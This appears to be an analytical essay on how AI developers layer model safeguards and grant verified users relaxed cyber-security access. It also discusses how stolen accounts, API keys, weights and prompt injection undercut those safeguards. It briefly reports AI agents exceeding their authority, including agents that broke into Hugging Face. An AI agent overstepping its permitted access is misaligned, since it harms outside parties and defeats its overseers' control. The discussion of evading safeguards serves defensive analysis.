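VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with additional safeguards. The safeguards cut the success rate by about 70%. In an earlier test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, they cut the success rate over 200 attempts by only about 27%. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the expectation that safeguards help less against an attacker who can retry.

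Multiplying the failure rates of two layers would also be a mistake. If a model and a classifier each miss 5% of attacks, together they would miss 0.25% only if their errors were independent. In many products both are language models, and text that looks like a routine office procedure may get past both.

This doesn't contradict the argument that authority needs a limit outside the model. Someone can find and correct an administrator's mistake, and the same request then fails every time, but nobody can list in advance the sentences that will mislead a model. The reply shows that safeguards are worth having within that limit, but it doesn't justify removing the limit.

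### The division of work for the report assistant

| Task | Product control | Model safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who is asking | Sign-in, and the token from the employee's session | None |
| Select the records | The database returns only approved European records | Chooses the ones that answer the question |
| Choose the recipient | The mail tool accepts only Alice's address | Asks the employee if the request is unclear |
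| Deal with instructions in documents | No document can change the grant | Ignores them and reports them to the employee |
| Check the text of the summary | Data labels, where the company has them | Looks for customers' names and other details that Alice should not see |
| Notice changed circumstances | The grant expires on a fixed date | Mentions the price negotiations before sending |
| Protect the credentials | A broker keeps them | Declines to use any key it finds |

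The two columns are compatible if a model's judgement can only narrow what the assistant may do. The model or a classifier can stop a message, leave out a paragraph or refer a question to the employee. It cannot add Bob to the list or extend the grant, even if its reasons seem good. The product should run the model's checks first and its own checks last, on the exact message about to be sent, so that nothing can change between the product's checks and sending.

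A mistaken refusal then takes a minute of the employee's time, because she can read the summary and send it herself. A mistaken approval is more serious, since it could give Alice a confidential customer's name. If the company could not accept that even once, it should have the database leave customers' names out of the records it returns for partner summaries, rather than rely on the model to catch them.

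## Verified identity as a condition for using model capabilities

Suppose a security engineer at the company that runs the report assistant finds a flaw in its database software. To learn how urgently it needs fixing, she asks a model for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A thief who wanted the sales records could send an identical request.

OpenAI and Anthropic block most requests like hers by default and relax their safeguards for users they have verified, because the text of such a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. Permissions on data and tools aren't enough either, because she wants a capability of the model itself.

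### What a verified identity is evidence for

A developer can check four things about a user, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Check | Typical evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | A password or hardware key | The same person is back | Who that person is |
| Legal identity | A passport and a live selfie, or a business registration | A real person or firm stands behind the account | Whether they are competent or honest |
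| Professional standing | A certificate, or public credit for finding a flaw | They have done this work before | What they will do this afternoon |
| Declared purpose | An application form | They have accepted a limit | Whether the form is true |

Knowing a person's legal identity tells a developer little about their intentions, but it makes it possible to hold them accountable. The developer can refuse a banned user a new account, and the police can find her. A declared purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can write a plausible one, but OpenAI makes an organisation's answers and attestations part of its contract, so lying in them may be a breach.

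### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, the company's suite of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red adds exploit development and other advanced testing.

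OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards. Daybreak Blue removed the screening around the model, but completion rose only to 2.0% because the model still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. A developer can switch a classifier off for one verified user, but OpenAI needed a second model to relax trained refusals this far. The test covered only advanced requests, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence.

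When OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, only a small group of testers had its full hacking capabilities. The group included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the other organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these arrangements, among others:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
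| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding app then switch it on when they need it. This applies least privilege to the model's safeguards, since users' other work stays under the standard ones.

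Individuals also need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key. Someone who removes their last qualifying key can lose their approval, though they keep their ordinary ChatGPT account. They must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply.

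### Anthropic's two configurations and three tiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as two configurations of one model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and requires approval. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic applied the difference in safeguards when the model ran rather than building it into the weights.

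Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October. They replaced an earlier single-level scheme and Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
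| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government ID and describe their work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to test them, must show that the company has a security programme and that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance. The team also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report.

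Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much each access tier relaxes the model's safeguards. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage hacking exercises. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access, the lowest tier, therefore still stops most attacks of this kind, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen account.

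Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, and people review what its automated systems flag. If it sees a violation of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its discretion. An organisation that exceeds its approved number of users in Red Team or Specialized Access loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

Since October, the programme has added Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic made available on 30 November to verified government security teams through Amazon's cloud for US public bodies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires a phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived keys.

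### A separate scheme for biology

Verification for security work does not change Claude's biology safeguards. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes it as open to vetted people and organisations whose work is affected by the biology restrictions. According to devtake, when Anthropic announced plans for such a scheme alongside Mythos 5, it intended to lift the biology safeguards for biomedical researchers but keep the cyber ones. The same article reports that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days.

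Separate approvals for biology and cybersecurity capabilities make sense because a virologist's credentials don't show that she needs software exploits. The possible harms also differ, since a software company can repair a flaw once someone reports it, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

### The case for verified access, and its weak points

The argument for these schemes can be put as a rough condition. A developer should relax a safeguard for a group of users if

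p × H < (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of the group who would misuse the capability. H is the extra harm each misuser could do with access, and B is the extra good each honest user could do, both compared with what that person could do without it. Nobody knows these values precisely, but the condition shows what each part of the argument has to establish.

Exploits help defenders as well as attackers, since a defender can use one to prove that a flaw matters. If a capability helped only attackers, it would have no legitimate benefit and nobody should have it. Critics can reply that much security work is plainly defensive, and that better safeguards would allow it for everyone without identity checks. Anthropic does allow code review and the patching of known flaws on its general models. But it wrote in mid-2026 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust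 enough for the general release of a model with more dangerous security capabilities. Identity checks partly make up for classifiers that can't separate defensive from offensive use precisely enough, so the case for identity checks should weaken as classifiers improve.

Verification is useful only if identity and purpose help predict how a person will use the model. They probably do, because someone with a public record of reporting flaws has a career to lose. The strongest objection is that an approved professional tester has the skill to do harm and can change her mind after the check. A developer also learns little about each employee by verifying an organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan made this point to IT Brew (2025) about an earlier OpenAI scheme, and argued that developers also need to profile how users behave. To address these risks, Anthropic's higher tiers require background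 checks and admit only members of the team named in the application.

An honest user's agent may also exceed its authority, as the AI Security Institute's agent did in the institute's July test. Verifying the institute's staff would not have prevented the attacks on outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It recommends that Daybreak customers isolate their agents and have an automated reviewer check actions that need extra permissions.

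The more harm one attacker can do, the more accurate verification must be. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 are attackers and the rest are defenders. Verification stops 18 attackers and wrongly rejects 500 defenders, which leaves two attackers and 9,480 defenders. If one attacker does as much harm as 1,000 defenders do good, admitting this group is worthwhile, whereas admitting everyone would not have been. If one attacker does as much harm as 10,000 defenders do good, admitting even the verified group does more harm than good.

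The help pages for the two programmes give no error rates. To apply for Red Team Access, a small testing company without stronger proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent document, such as a redacted test report. It must also attest to its security controls. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a company that matches the description may still be rejected. These checks make deception harder, but a patient attacker could try to build a suitable firm, and one backed by a government would have the resources to do so.

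Stricter checks also make honest users give up more privacy. They hand over identity documents, and the developer may keep their prompts. A security team's prompts can describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems, which makes the stored data worth stealing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

The most impressive evidence of benefit comes from Project Glasswing, whose members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figure does not show how many of the flaws the partners have repaired. It also does not show how many they would have found with a generally available model, the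 comparison that B requires.

Restricting access can also hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates from leading models. In July 2026, after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the people responding could not use frontier models during the incident. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It can do so only for teams that already have approval, because few victims can wait days for a review during an attack.

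Access is also unequal. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Independent researchers cannot apply for either company's higher tiers. They may be as skilled as anyone in a company's red team, but they have no employer to vouch for them.

These schemes also give the developers power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. OpenAI considers its own security products an important source of revenue, so it may be choosing among firms that compete with it. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic reduces the problem by publishing detailed criteria and letting rejected applicants try again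 after seven days, but it still judges every application itself. Letting applicants appeal to an independent body would address the problem better.

I think the argument is strongest for defensive tiers, where the remaining safeguards keep H low. It is weakest for tools that write complete exploits, where the harm from a few wrong approvals could outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

### When someone steals verified access

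A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its relaxed safeguards. The identity check took place before the takeover, and the model receives nothing that distinguishes the thief from the account's owner. The safety of verified access therefore depends on ordinary account security.

Theft of model access is well documented. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a complaint in a federal court in Virginia against ten unnamed people. It accused them of using API keys, the secret strings programs use to authenticate, belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft, they had software that generated images with the stolen keys and was designed to get around the content controls. In February 2025 the company added that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including non-consensual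 intimate images of celebrities. The keys were not from a trusted-access programme, where thieves would have fewer safeguards to get around.

Prompt injection can have the same effect without theft. If a verified analyst's agent follows instructions hidden in the malware it is examining, it does so under the safeguards that were relaxed for the analyst.

The main countermeasures work at different moments:

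| Measure | What it prevents or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Theft of a password through a fake website | Malware on a computer that is already signed in, and stolen API keys |
| Short-lived keys | Use of an old key found in a file or log | Anything the thief does before the key expires |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Use of a stolen key from elsewhere | An attacker inside the company's network |
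| Usage monitoring | Long or unusual misuse | Requests that resemble the customer's normal work |
| Rapid suspension | Further use after detection | Exploits that the thief already has |

A hardware key resists phishing because its signature covers the address of the website that requested it. If a fake OpenAI page obtains a signature, the real site will reject it. Unlike a password, the credential also can't be copied off the device remotely, according to SecurityBrief. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI planned to require hardware keys from individual members by 1 September 2026. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October.

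Programs can't press a button on a hardware key, so their credentials need separate protection. Until 15 December, Defense Access allows API keys that expire within seven days. That is long enough for a thief to exploit a stolen key, as the Salesloft theft showed. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, which authenticates a program by its workload identity instead of a stored key. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about the two higher tiers. The application checklist includes issuing new API keys at least every seven days, but the set-up instructions require API keys to be off.

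For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. It has also added monitoring and made the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Monitoring is hardest in the access tiers where it matters most. Red teams imitate attackers, so requests from a thief using a red team's account may look like normal use. A request aimed at systems outside the customer's own would be a better warning sign than the technique it involves. Suspension also has to be quick and accurate, because a false alarm could cut defenders off during a real attack. Preventing account theft should take priority over detecting it, because suspending an account cannot take back an exploit the thief already has.

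### Public or stolen weights

All these schemes rely on the developer's servers, which check the user's account and select the safeguards that apply before the model answers her request. Someone who has the model's weights can run it on her own computers without an identity check. She can leave out the classifiers and train the model further to weaken its refusals, and the developer can't monitor her or suspend her access.

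Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without an identity check. A company that hosts such a model can verify its own customers, and a licence can forbid misuse, but neither stops a person with a private copy. Some security researchers therefore object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, as The Vanguard USA reports. The objection has some force, because if attackers can get a similar capability elsewhere, withholding it prevents little harm and defenders need it more. But it applies only to capabilities that open-weight models already have, and a restricted model may be much more capable. In that case, verification gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

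Someone who stole a model's weights could avoid identity checks because they would not need an account, though they would still need powerful computers to run a large model. The theft of a specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber would be especially serious because its developer has already trained it to refuse less. A company cannot revoke a stolen copy of the weights, although it can replace a stolen key in minutes.
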